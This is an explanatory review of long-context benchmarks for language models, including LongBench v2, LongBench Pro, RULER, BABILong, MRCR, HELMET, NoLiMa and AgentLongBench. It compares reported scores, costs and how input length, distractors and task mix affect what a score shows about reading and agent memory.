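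*LEAPS* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for learning patterns and tracking changes in long texts, describes LongBench v2 as a test of recall only. That seems too harsh, since some questions ask for the order of four events in a novel, and others for a translation from a language the model has to learn from a vocabulary book. Neither answer is written in the text. Still, the multiple-choice format makes these questions easier, because the model only has to recognise the right order or translation among four options, not produce it.

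### LongBench v2 scores in 2026

Two years on, developers still report LongBench v2 results. The *A.X K2* report lists scores for four open-weight models on all 503 questions: 64.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, 63.8% for GLM-5.1, 62.2% for A.X K2 and 61.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The table compares Qwen3.5-397B's score with the reviewers' score and with the score for GPT-4o's direct answers from 2024.

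| Category | Questions | Median words | Reviewers | GPT-4o (2024) | Qwen3.5-397B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 175 | 51,000 | 55% | 48.6% | 62.3% |
| Several documents | 125 | 34,000 | 36% | 44.0% | 58.4% |
| Learning from the text | 81 | 71,000 | 63% | 58.0% | 75.3% |
| Long-dialogue history | 39 | 25,000 | 79% | 46.2% | 76.9% |
| Code repositories | 50 | 167,000 | 44% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
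| Tables and knowledge graphs | 33 | 49,000 | 73% | 51.5% | 60.6% |

The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 63.3% on the official *LongBench v2* leaderboard. The open models of 2026 are about level with Google's best model from the year before. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) reports results for a newer closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, on 50 of the longer questions. The model got 60% to 68% of them right, a difference of only four questions, depending on whether it read the text directly or explored it with various sets of agent tools. On OOLONG-synth, the counting and comparison test on which GPT-5.4's scores fell as the text got longer, every set of tools beat direct reading, by 6 to 22 points.

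Small differences in LongBench v2 scores mean little because, with 503 questions, the margin of error is about four points either way, more than the gap between the first and last of the four open models. SKT's engineers also found Chinese characters in 87 questions, although Bai and colleagues describe the data as entirely English. Without those questions, A.X K2 rose from third place to second. The effect on single categories was larger. A.X K2's code score fell from 54% to 40%, because it had answered 15 of the 20 affected code questions correctly but only 12 of the other 30.

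Reports also differ in which questions they include. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for images and text, gives results only for texts of up to 128,000 words and discards any item that doesn't fit the context window. SKT's engineers kept such items but cut out the middle of the text. To interpret a LongBench v2 score in a launch announcement, a reader needs to know whether the developer discarded or shortened the items that didn't fit.

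### The long-dialogue questions

Long-dialogue history is the category closest to agent memory. Bai and colleagues included it because chatbots and agents need to handle longer histories, and they call the ability it tests "memory". The category has 39 questions, under 8% of the benchmark, and the median history is 25,000 words.

Twenty of the questions are about game histories from GAMA-Bench, a test in which several language models play classic games against each other. Some of the games reward cooperation and others reward betrayal. Annotators received logs of play and wrote questions such as which player was the most selfish in the fourth round. The logs have a median length of 13,000 words. They record play between models in a game, and no user returns later with a new request.

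The other 19 use conversations between a user and an assistant, with a median of 77,000 words. Bai and colleagues took the conversations from LongMemEval, a benchmark for the long-term memory of chat assistants, and had annotators write new questions, such as "How long have I been living in my current apartment in Shinjuku?" They describe the source histories as containing over 500 sessions each. That would average only about 150 words per session at the median length, so they probably used versions with fewer sessions.

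In 2024 these questions gave very erratic results:

| Model | Correct of 39, with the history | Correct of 39, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 15 |
| GLM-4-9B | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 9 |

GPT-4o answered 46.2% of the questions correctly with the history and 38.5% without it, a difference of three questions. Two models did slightly worse when they could read the conversation. GLM-4-Plus seems to have gained most, but it got only four questions right without the text, far fewer than the ten or so expected from guessing. It may often have declined to choose an option, and the benchmark counts a reply without a valid choice as wrong. There are too few questions to tell from the 2024 results whether GPT-4o made real use of the histories.

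The four newer models in the *A.X K2* report answered between 29 and 31 of the 39 questions correctly, and the reviewers answered 31. The gain from 18 to about 30 is too large to be chance, so models have improved at answering questions about a long conversation in their context. The category can no longer rank strong models, because one lucky guess moves a score by 2.6 points.

How the model receives the conversation matters more for agent memory than the score. The prompt asks the model to read the following text, gives the complete history, and then adds the question and its options. The evidence for the Shinjuku question may lie in several sessions, and the word "current" suggests that an earlier address could produce a stale answer, so in the original chats the question depends on information across sessions. LongBench v2 joins those sessions into one long text with marks between them,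 so the question no longer tests saving or retrieval. When a text exceeds the window, the test software removes the middle regardless of its content, which would be a poor memory policy.

*BudgetBench* (2026) proposes a way to test memory strategies in agents that run on local machines. It would reuse the LongBench texts with a fixed limit on how much the model may see, so the score would also depend on how well a strategy selects material.

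### LongBench Pro

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, tried to keep natural texts while gaining some of RULER's control over length. They collected public documents in English and Chinese, including news, novels, laws, tables and code, and sorted them into six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The benchmark has 1,500 items, five for each combination of language, length and 25 kinds of task. Every length therefore has the same mix of tasks, unlike in LongBench v2. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) points out that LongBench v2 does not control length and difficulty separately.

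For each document, five language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, drafted questions with answers and explanations. Human annotators checked the drafts, corrected or discarded them, and normally kept a question only if at least one of the five models got it wrong. Additional reviewers then checked the answers. In an audit of 300 items, 97.3% had fully correct answers.

Scoring depends on the task. Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong, but a model that has to list contradictions between two contracts, for example, gets partial credit for finding some of them. The overall score averages all these measures, so it isn't the percentage of questions answered correctly.

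Chen and colleagues tested 46 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 73.4, followed by GPT-5 with 72.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 69.9. The five models that drafted the questions took five of the first six places. They were already strong models, so this doesn't prove that drafting the questions gave them an advantage, but the test is worth repeating with questions that other models drafted.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined only slightly with length, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. Most other models declined more clearly. A large advertised context window did not guarantee a good score, as MiniMax-Text-01, advertised at four million tokens, scored 45.0 overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that for the strongest models, length alone no longer makes the test much harder.

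The type of task made more difference. Chen and colleagues label each task by whether the answer depends on one part of the document or on evidence spread throughout it. The leading models scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower when the evidence was spread out. Average scores were above 80 for retrieving and ordering passages, but 57.7 for grouping and counting items across the whole text. Counting a user's client dinners since March would also depend on evidence spread throughout the text.

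The claim that long-context training matters more than model size rests on weaker evidence. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 256,000-token window scored 45.7, slightly above the 44.3 scored by an eight-billion-parameter version with a 128,000-token window. But the smaller model belongs to a later release, from July 2025, and its developers may have improved other parts of its training.

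Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 56.1 to 69.9 when it reasoned before answering. Older models not trained to reason this way gained almost nothing from a prompt to think step by step, and Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by a point.

LongBench Pro also groups its questions by difficulty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 50.8 on the Extreme group. That group contains only questions that at most one of five top models, including Gemini, had answered correctly, so a low score was expected. The score is weak evidence of how hard such questions are for later models.

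One of the 11 main task types, "Dialogue Memory & Long-Horizon Tracking", has 120 multiple-choice items, three times as many as LongBench v2's dialogue category. This type and the search for contradictions and rule violations were among the hardest, with average scores below 49. But the sample dialogue questions that Chen and colleagues publish differ a good deal from what a personal assistant has to remember. One involves choosing which of five summaries fits a chat about novels and films. The other is about a conversation in the screenplay of *Inception*, a film that may well be covered in a model's training data, and the question includes the page numbers of the scene.

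## How far the tests can be lengthened

LongBench Pro's longest texts have 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the leading models can take in. Testing the rest of the context window requires longer items, which are much easier to produce for a generated benchmark such as RULER than for one built from collected texts.

### The cost of a longer test

A program that generates test items can lengthen them with filler, such as more essays, or with distractors, such as more needles. Nobody has to read the longer text to find the answer, because the program placed the evidence. *Compress, Gather, and Recompute* (Song, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2025) extended RULER from 128K to a million tokens "using the same recipe".

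Longer tests are more expensive to run. RULER has 6,500 prompts at each length. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's November 2026 model costs $8 per million input tokens, or $16 per million for requests above 272,000 tokens. At those prices, the input for a full RULER run would cost about $200 at 4K and about $94,000 at 900,000 tokens. Testers can use fewer prompts, as Sandlund did with 65 per length, but then the scores are less precise.

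With collected texts, writing the questions is expensive too. LongBench v2's 503 questions took two months and cost 100,000 yuan, or about 200 yuan each. Bai and colleagues paid annotators 100 yuan for each accepted question, 50 more if it was hard, and a bonus for longer texts: 20 yuan for more than 32,000 words, 40 for more than 64,000 and 50 for more than 128,000. Even with the bonus, only 108 questions have texts in the longest group. The text for a finished question is also hard to lengthen. Adding unrelated documents, as the first LongBench did with its HotpotQA items, produces the kind of artificial text that a collected benchmark is supposed to avoid.

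Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniLongBench* that the first LongBench, whose texts are short by current standards, took some models 15 to 30 hours to complete on eight consumer graphics cards. They cut it to 237 items, which reduced the computation required to 4.5% of the original.

To choose the items, Huang and colleagues started from records of how 20 models had scored on the full benchmark. They turned each item into an embedding, compressed it to ten numbers, and fitted a formula for the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly:

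$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-e_j^{\top}\theta_i+\beta_j)}$$

Here $\theta_i$ describes the model, $e_j$ describes the item, and $\beta_j$ acts as the item's difficulty. Two items with similar values of $e_j$ and $\beta_j$ give much the same information about a model, so Huang and colleagues grouped similar items and kept one from each group. A new model answers only these 237 items, and the formula estimates its score on the rest.

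Across more than 60 models, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the full results, where 1 would mean an identical order. The high correlation is partly due to the range of models, from the first Llama, with a 2K window, to DeepSeek-V3, which makes many pairs easy to put in order. Two similar models would be harder to separate, especially on a single dataset, since some datasets keep only four or six items. Huang and colleagues also report that random samples of 5% or less often preserve the order fairly well, but they left out the worst-matching quarter of their samples before the analysis. The method needs 20 models to run the full benchmark first. Later runs then take less computation, but the method doesn't provide longer questions.

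### What changes along with the length

When a model scores lower on a longer test, the length may not be the only reason. RULER lengthens some tests by adding essays around a needle, which shrinks the relevant share of the text. It lengthens others by adding needles, which also adds distractors, so a lower score could come from the extra text, the extra distractors or both.

In LongBench v2 the mix of tasks also changes with length. The reviewers answered 47.2% of the questions correctly on texts under 32,000 words, 59.1% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 53.7% on longer ones. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 62.6%, 53.5% and 58.1% on the same groups. The reviewers probably did worst on the shortest texts because the hardest topics happen to have short texts. They had only 15 minutes, so longer texts can hardly have made the questions easier. They got 22% of the questions about several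 academic documents right, where the median text is 27,000 words long, and 75% of the questions about the order of events in a novel, where the median is 96,000.

The three scores therefore don't show how any model's performance declines as length increases. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing different models within the same length group. LongBench-E and LongBench Pro reduce the problem by using the same mix of tasks at every length, but the questions and documents still differ from one length to the next.

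A controlled comparison keeps the question, the evidence and the answer fixed and adds only irrelevant text. The tester first runs the item with no added text, to see how hard it is, and then repeats it at 4K, 32K, 128K and so on. Any consistent fall in the score must come from the added text. That text also shrinks the relevant share of the input and may move the pieces of evidence further apart, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate from the effect of length.

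### BABILong

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle. It is based on bAbI, an older set of 20 simple reasoning tasks in which a program simulates people moving around and picking things up. In one item, which contains the sentences "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway", the question is where the milk is, and the answer is the hallway. BABILong scatters such sentences through the text of a long book, adding the book's sentences in order until the item reaches the chosen length.

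Without any book text, the median model correctly answered 99% of questions depending on one fact, 64% of those depending on two and 38% of those depending on three. A model that scores 35% on the three-fact questions at 128K may therefore have lost very little accuracy because of the longer text. Without this baseline, a reader would probably attribute all of the model's errors to length.

Length affected scores on the easier questions. Kuratov and colleagues treat 85% as satisfactory but say testers should adapt this threshold to the task. On one-fact questions, most models stayed above 85% only up to 4K tokens. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B did so up to 16K, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest Qwen2.5 model up to 64K. On two-fact questions, no model reached 85% with book text, and only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached it without. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that popular models use only 10–20%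 of their context effectively. That figure depends heavily on the threshold and the task, since the results for one-fact questions alone range from 5% to 50%. It also describes models from 2024.

BABILong comes closer than RULER to testing whether a model can tell current facts from outdated ones, which is one difficulty of agent memory. In its stories, Mary may visit several rooms, and only her latest move counts. Searching the text for relevant passages worked badly for this reason. When Kuratov and colleagues gave models only the sentences most similar to the question, accuracy was about 60% on one-fact questions at any length and fell below random guessing on two-fact and three-fact questions. A search for the milk finds the sentence in which Mary picks it up but can miss the one in which she walks to the hallway, because that sentence doesn't mention milk.

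However, short statements about Mary look out of place in a novel used as filler, and Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that this helps models pick them out, particularly after a few solved examples. The real distractors are the other simulated facts, with up to about 300 in the three-fact task. Adding more of the book doesn't increase their number, whereas distractors in an assistant's memory tend to increase as the memory grows.

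Kuratov and colleagues supply ready-made test items of up to 10 million tokens and have tested models at up to 50 million. The models that managed these lengths were small and had a recurrent memory. One of them, RMT, reads 512 tokens at a time and passes a small set of numbers from each segment to the next. After training on inputs of up to 16K tokens, it still worked at 11.1 million tokens, over 600 times that length. A related model, ARMT, reached 50 million.

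These models have to save information before they move on, as an agent does between sessions. But the researchers trained RMT separately for each task, with 10,000 examples, so it had learned what kind of fact to keep.

### RULER at 256K and a million tokens

AI21 Labs extended RULER to 256K tokens to test its own models, which combine Transformer and Mamba layers. Its technical report, *Jamba-1.5* (2024), gives the larger model 95.1% at 128K and 93.9% at 256K. The smaller model scored 89.8% at 128K and 86.1% at 256K, where it was just above RULER's 85.6% threshold for effective length. The report calls them the only models with a confirmed effective length of 256K.

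That claim depends on the score of one competitor, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every other competitor had dropped below the threshold by 128K, but Hsieh and colleagues had reported 94.4% for Gemini at that length. AI21's engineers tested Gemini themselves at 256K and got 65.1%. They also couldn't reproduce the published scores at shorter lengths, despite what they describe as much effort. Gemini often refused or failed to answer, and they suspected that Google had changed the model since the preview version Hsieh and colleagues tested.

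The report nevertheless prints 94.4% at 128K and 65.1% at 256K in one row, although the two scores come from different testers and probably from different versions of the model. A reader could easily mistake the difference for a collapse in performance. Because of the refusals, 65.1% is also a poor measure of how much of the text Gemini could use.

Song and colleagues used RULER at a length of one million tokens to test REFORM, a method for handling inputs that exceed a model's window. The model first reads the input in 32,000-token pieces and stores a compact representation of every token. REFORM then compares these representations with the question at the end of the input, selects the most relevant passages, and has the model process those again in full. Song and colleagues limited the selection to 8,000 tokens for Mistral NeMo, an open model from 2024.

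With this model, REFORM scored 79.9% at 64K tokens, 84.6% at 300K and 75.5% at a million. Since the score rose between 64K and 300K, something other than length must have caused much of the loss at 64K. For comparison, Song and colleagues removed the middle of the input, and the same model scored 32.6% at 64K and 10.8% at a million. Both of the longest runs count as tests at a million tokens, although the model did not receive most of the text in the truncated run.

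### Texts longer than the window

The longest text in LongBench v2 has 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. In the first evaluation, the ten open models all had windows of 128,000 tokens. The evaluation software cut the middle out of longer texts, so these models received less than 5% of the longest one. GPT-6.2 Astra, which TrustList lists with a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, could read about a third of that text in one request.

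A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 96,000 words, so the software shortened every text in the longest group, which starts at 128,000 words, and presumably some in the middle group. Qwen2.5-72B was missing at least a quarter of every text in the longest group, yet it scored 41.7% there and 34.0% on the middle group. The higher score therefore can't be evidence that it used 128,000 words or more.

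Cutting the texts may also have influenced which questions entered the benchmark. The three models that screened the questions received shortened texts too, so they could fail a question because the evidence was missing, even if it was easy for anyone with the full document. The question would then pass as sufficiently difficult. The three-minute rule for human reviewers probably caught some of these questions, but not easy ones that took longer than that to look up.

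Anyone testing how a model handles 2 million words has to report both the length of the original text and how much of it the model received.

### MRCR and GraphWalks

For lengths near a million tokens, OpenAI and Anthropic have published results on two generated tests, MRCR and GraphWalks.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) gives the model a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, among hundreds of other requests, and get a different poem each time. The final instruction would be to repeat the third poem about rain. The model must tell very similar passages apart by their order and copy the right one.

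The score is a match ratio between the model's answer and the correct text:

$$r=\frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number of characters in both texts. A model that copies the poem with a few mistakes gets most of the credit, and a model that gives the wrong poem can still get some. So an average of 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the answers were correct.

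OpenAI reported MRCR results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using the version with eight identical requests. The model scored 100.0% on conversations of 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% on those of 512K to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The number of identical requests stays at eight as the conversation grows, so these scores mainly measure how well the models handle additional, less similar text. That text was almost no problem for Astra within the lengths tested.

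Scores from different companies are harder to compare. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.2 at 256K. The first figure comes from Anthropic's own test, with the model set to reason as much as possible, and the second from OpenAI. *TAI #183*, an issue of Towards AI's newsletter on the release of GPT-5.2, reports that the model stays near 100% up to 256K. The two GPT-5.2 results probably come from versions of MRCR with different numbers of identical requests, and a score is almost meaningless without that number.

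GraphWalks gives the model a list of connections in a network and asks it to follow them. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS &lt;128k* describes the main task as a breadth-first search that returns the nodes reachable at a given depth. In a made-up example with the connections A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and D→F, the nodes two steps from A are D and E. In a long item, the model has to find the first connections before it knows which others to look for, so one search of the text isn't enough.

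The long text in GraphWalks is a list of a network's connections, nearly all of which are distractors for any particular question. Lengthening an item therefore adds distractors, whereas lengthening a BABILong item only adds more of the book. If a model scores lower on GraphWalks at a million tokens than at 128K, the larger network may contribute as much to the drop as the additional tokens.

Scores at a million tokens still leave room for improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 79.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 68.1% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the search task. In Hacker News' *System Card*, a commenter's list of the same results also gives 74.3% for Mythos Preview. Readers can't use these scores to tell whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models handle a million tokens better, because OpenAI's results for Astra don't include GraphWalks and its MRCR comparison leaves the entries for Claude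 blank.

### Length and number of sessions

The table gives each benchmark's length range. A conversation with hundreds of turns in one prompt counts as one session, and so do the joined chat histories in LongBench v2.

| Benchmark | Length range | Generated or collected | Can testers lengthen it at will? | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 4K to 128K tokens, extended to 1M | Mostly generated | Yes | 1 |
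| BABILong | No filler to 10M tokens, with runs up to 50M | Generated facts in collected books | Yes | 1 |
| MRCR | Up to 1M tokens | Generated | Yes | 1 |
| GraphWalks | Up to 1M tokens | Generated | Yes | 1 |
| LongBench | Dataset averages of 1,235 to 18,409 words for English and code | Mostly collected | Only where filler is acceptable | 1 |
| LongBench v2 | 8,000 to 2M words | Collected | No | 1 |
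| LongBench Pro | 8K to 256K tokens | Collected | No | 1 |

A tester can lengthen a RULER item a hundredfold, from 4K to 400K tokens, and the number of sessions stays at one.

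## What a long-context score shows about reading

A RULER score may not show how well a model reads, even though the benchmark puts the whole text in the prompt. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether its artificial tasks predict results on real ones, which researchers at Princeton University and Intel tested later in 2024.

### Synthetic scores and real tasks

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, ran 59 models on seven categories of task, at five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. One category, synthetic recall, consists of three needle tasks from RULER and a lookup in a long list of keys and values. The other six imitate things people do with long inputs:

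- answering questions from passages that a search returned;
- answering with citations to the supporting passages;
- ranking passages by how well they match a search query;
- learning to classify short texts from examples in the prompt;
- answering questions about novels and film scripts;
- summarising novels and legal documents.

Yen and colleagues rejected ROUGE, the word-overlap measure used in the first LongBench, for scoring summaries. At 128K tokens, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same ROUGE scores on summaries of novels, 17.0 and 17.3. When GPT-4o judged the summaries by comparing their claims with those in a reference summary, it gave its own 32.9 and Llama's 15.3. GPT-4o was partly judging its own work, but people who checked its verdicts largely agreed with them.

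To see whether synthetic scores predict the others, Yen and colleagues ranked 35 models on each task at 128K and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in the two rankings, and $n$ is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With 35 models and no ties, a value of 0.8 means a model's two ranks typically differ by about six.

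The original needle test never correlated above 0.8 with any real task, and the correlation for RULER's average score was always below 0.85. These scores can separate strong models from weak ones, but they are a poor guide for choosing between two similar models.

Synthetic tasks with distractors, such as RULER's multi-key needles, predicted results on real tasks better than the plain needle test did. Questions over retrieved passages, particularly HotpotQA, were the best predictors. RULER pads its HotpotQA items with random passages, but HELMET uses passages that a search ranked as relevant to the question, so a model can't filter them out as off-topic.

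The plain needle test predicts performance on other tasks poorly, partly because most models score either near 100% or near zero. At 128K, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both scored 100% on the needle test, but GPT-4o scored 50.0 on ranking passages and 44.3 on citing them, while Llama scored 14.0 and 2.9. Llama scored 67.0 and 36.3 at 8K, so it could do both tasks when the input was short.

Among the real tasks, scores for learning from examples and for citing passages also correlated weakly with scores in the other categories, so Yen and colleagues recommend testing several kinds of task.

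### Why a shared word makes retrieval easy

RULER's needle questions repeat a key from the needle, such as "quiet-harbour". Language models find related text through attention, which compares each token with earlier ones and gives the closest matches the most weight. A repeated key is an almost exact match, so the needle is easy to find even in a very long input if nothing else in the text resembles the key.

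Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, removed the words shared by the question and the sentence that answers it. In one item, a long text contains the sentence "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to connect the museum with the city to recognise the sentence as relevant. Other questions require two such steps.

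GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly in short texts but 69.7% at 32K. Most other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores. When Modarressi and colleagues added a literal match to the two-step questions, accuracy at 32K rose from 25.9% to 87.2%. The text was as long as before, so length reduced accuracy mainly when the model had no matching word to go by.

NoLiMa also tests general knowledge. The Chroma study discussed below counted 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs as requiring outside facts, such as where the Kiasma museum is. But missing knowledge can't explain GPT-4o's decline with length, because its short-text score shows that it knew nearly all of these facts.

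Results for two small open models show how far NoLiMa can diverge from an easier test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports their accuracy on NoLiMa and on a task called QA-1, apparently RULER's single-passage questions:

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
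| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Someone who saw only the QA-1 scores would think both models were fairly good, and about equally good, at reading 32K tokens. Both are small models from before 2026, so the table doesn't show how today's leading models would do.

A correct answer to a NoLiMa question could be a lucky guess at a name. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore also requires the model to cite the needle, in texts of up to a million characters. It adds items in which a second needle contradicts common knowledge. If the text placed the Kiasma museum in Oslo, for example, the answer would show whether the model had used the text or its own knowledge that the museum is in Helsinki.

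### Position and length

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that a model's accuracy could depend on where the evidence appeared in its input. They gave models a question and a set of passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage came first or last and lower in between. In the worst cases, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than it was without any passages. HELMET accounts for this effect by putting the answer at six different depths in most of its retrieved-passage tasks.

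The effect of position doesn't appear in every test. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Position made no notable difference in their needle test, but accuracy fell as they added irrelevant text while keeping the needle and question fixed. It fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question, although the stronger models had handled the same pairs well in short inputs.

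Distractors made the decline steeper. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The distractors included advice from a professor, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the writer no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one. Both count as failures in a plain accuracy score, but a user asking about an allergy would much rather hear that the assistant isn't sure than get a wrong answer.

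Hong and colleagues also tested questions about long chat histories. The models did better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given the full history of about 113,000. A real search would have to find those parts without knowing the answer, so the comparison shows how much extra text hurts performance, not how much any particular memory system would help. This distinction matters because all three authors work at Chroma, which sells a retrieval database and gains if customers come to distrust long prompts. They published their code, and NoLiMa also found a decline on questions that share few words with the relevant text.

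*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models got worse at solving problems as inputs grew longer, even though they could retrieve everything they needed. This happened even when the added text was blank space. A needle test would miss this failure because a model can pass by repeating the needle.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation*, from November 2026, changes how a model represents the positions of tokens. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4K and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32K. How the model handles position therefore seems to explain part of its low scores, but the adjusted model still lost almost half of its score between 4K and 32K.

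The clearest evidence about length for newer models comes from *LEAPS*, whose first author also led HELMET. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other 2026 models on inputs of 512K tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on recall tasks from RULER and HELMET but far worse on state tracking, where the model has to work out the current state of something from a long series of changes. In one task, balls lie under cups on 100 tables, and the text lists thousands of swaps. The model has to say where the balls on one table end up, which no single sentence in the text states.

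On this task and two others, about piles of coins and a list of market orders, the leading models were often no better than a simple guess. Code would make the cup swaps easy to track, but *LEAPS* told the models not to use it, so an agent with a code tool might do much better. A longer input also contains more swaps, and missing one can make the answer wrong, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of length alone. It does show that a near-perfect recall score is little evidence that a model can keep track of changes.

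### Reading an agent's log

Agents also must read records of their own work, which look very different from novels or essays. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of a guessing game about Pokémon, fictional creatures with types, abilities and numerical statistics. In each round, a player queries a search tool, receives a list of candidates and guesses one. The game then shows which attributes were right and whether the numbers were too high or too low.

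A program generates rounds until the log reaches one of eight lengths between 32K and 4M tokens. The tested model receives the log and a question about it. The model may have to say whether a creature appeared in the tool results of two particular rounds, how often a value appeared in the feedback, or which creature satisfies all the conditions. A program can check every answer exactly.

The log comes in two formats. In the short format, the tool returns only candidates that meet all the conditions of a query, so a log of a given length contains many rounds. In the long format, it returns a separate list for each condition, so there are fewer rounds with much more text in each. For each kind of question, Fang and colleagues estimated how many tokens a model has to go through to gather the evidence. GPT-4.1's results on logs of 128K tokens were:

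| Format of tool results | Question about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Long | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Total length was the same in all four cases, but accuracy ranged from 25% to 68%. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of text the model has to go through. That is plausible, but the questions about tool results also involve different operations from those about feedback, and four averages aren't enough to separate the two causes.

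Total length also mattered. Among three models from 2025, GPT-4.1 scored below 30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40 at a million tokens, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million.

In a second version, Fang and colleagues replaced the names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84". GPT-4.1 had scored roughly 30–40% on questions asking for the creature that meets all the conditions, in shorter logs with real names. With codes, nearly every model scored close to zero. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on prior knowledge of Pokémon. Codes may also be harder to tell apart than names, so this may not explain the whole drop.

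Fang and colleagues also connected RAG and three agent-memory systems to an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. At most lengths, the model did better when it read the log directly. But each system was set to retrieve only five items per question, which is very few when the answer depends on conditions from across the whole game.

AgentLongBench thus adds repetitive, machine-written text and questions about a situation that develops over hundreds of rounds. For models without a memory system, it is still a reading test, because the whole log is in one context window. A rule-based simulated player makes all the queries and guesses, so the tested model never has to decide what to write down for later. The hidden creature also stays the same within a game, so new feedback narrows the choice without making earlier feedback false, whereas a user's allergy or address can change.

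### The argument over synthetic tests

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), the paper that introduced NoCha, makes three objections to needle tests: a needle contains only a little evidence, it is easy to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and finding it is a poor stand-in for real work. HELMET's correlations support the third objection. The evidence for the second is mixed. In the Chroma study, models found needles about academic search more easily than needles about writing when both were hidden in Paul Graham's essays, but the topic made hardly any difference when the needles were hidden in academic papers.

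A more recent comparison seems to support the critics, but its scores probably overstate the gap in reading ability. Rossi (2026), in *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention*, tested four open models on inputs of 32K tokens. The models scored 96–100% on RULER's multi-key needles and only 16–41% on LongBench v2's medium-length questions. But even the shortest text in that group has about 43,000 tokens, so Rossi had to cut the middle out of every text and may have removed the evidence from some. Two of the models also scored below the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests trouble with the answer format. The model that scored 41% was the only one whose answer Rossi had started for it.

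Synthetic tests avoid several of the problems with realistic ones. A tester can change one thing at a time, as Modarressi and colleagues did when they added a matching word to the question. A program can mark the answers exactly, without relying on word-overlap scores or a judge model. Invented facts keep a model from answering from what it learned in training, which is why *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) generates its texts.

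The choice between synthetic and realistic texts may matter less than the dispute implies. NoLiMa and the cup-swapping task are synthetic, and they expose weaknesses that RULER's easier tasks don't. HELMET's best predictor, HotpotQA, combines real passages into an artificial long text. In all the hard tests, the model can't succeed by matching a distinctive word, because the wording differs, many passages look relevant, or the answer has to be worked out.

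### What high and low scores support

A high score is good evidence that a model can find and use the kind of information in the test at the tested length. It helps predict performance on other texts only if they are about as hard to search. A perfect score on a plain needle test shows little more than that the model can process an input of that length and copy from it. High scores on NoLiMa and on HELMET's retrieved-passage questions would support a broader claim, but they would not show that the model can count or keep track of changes.

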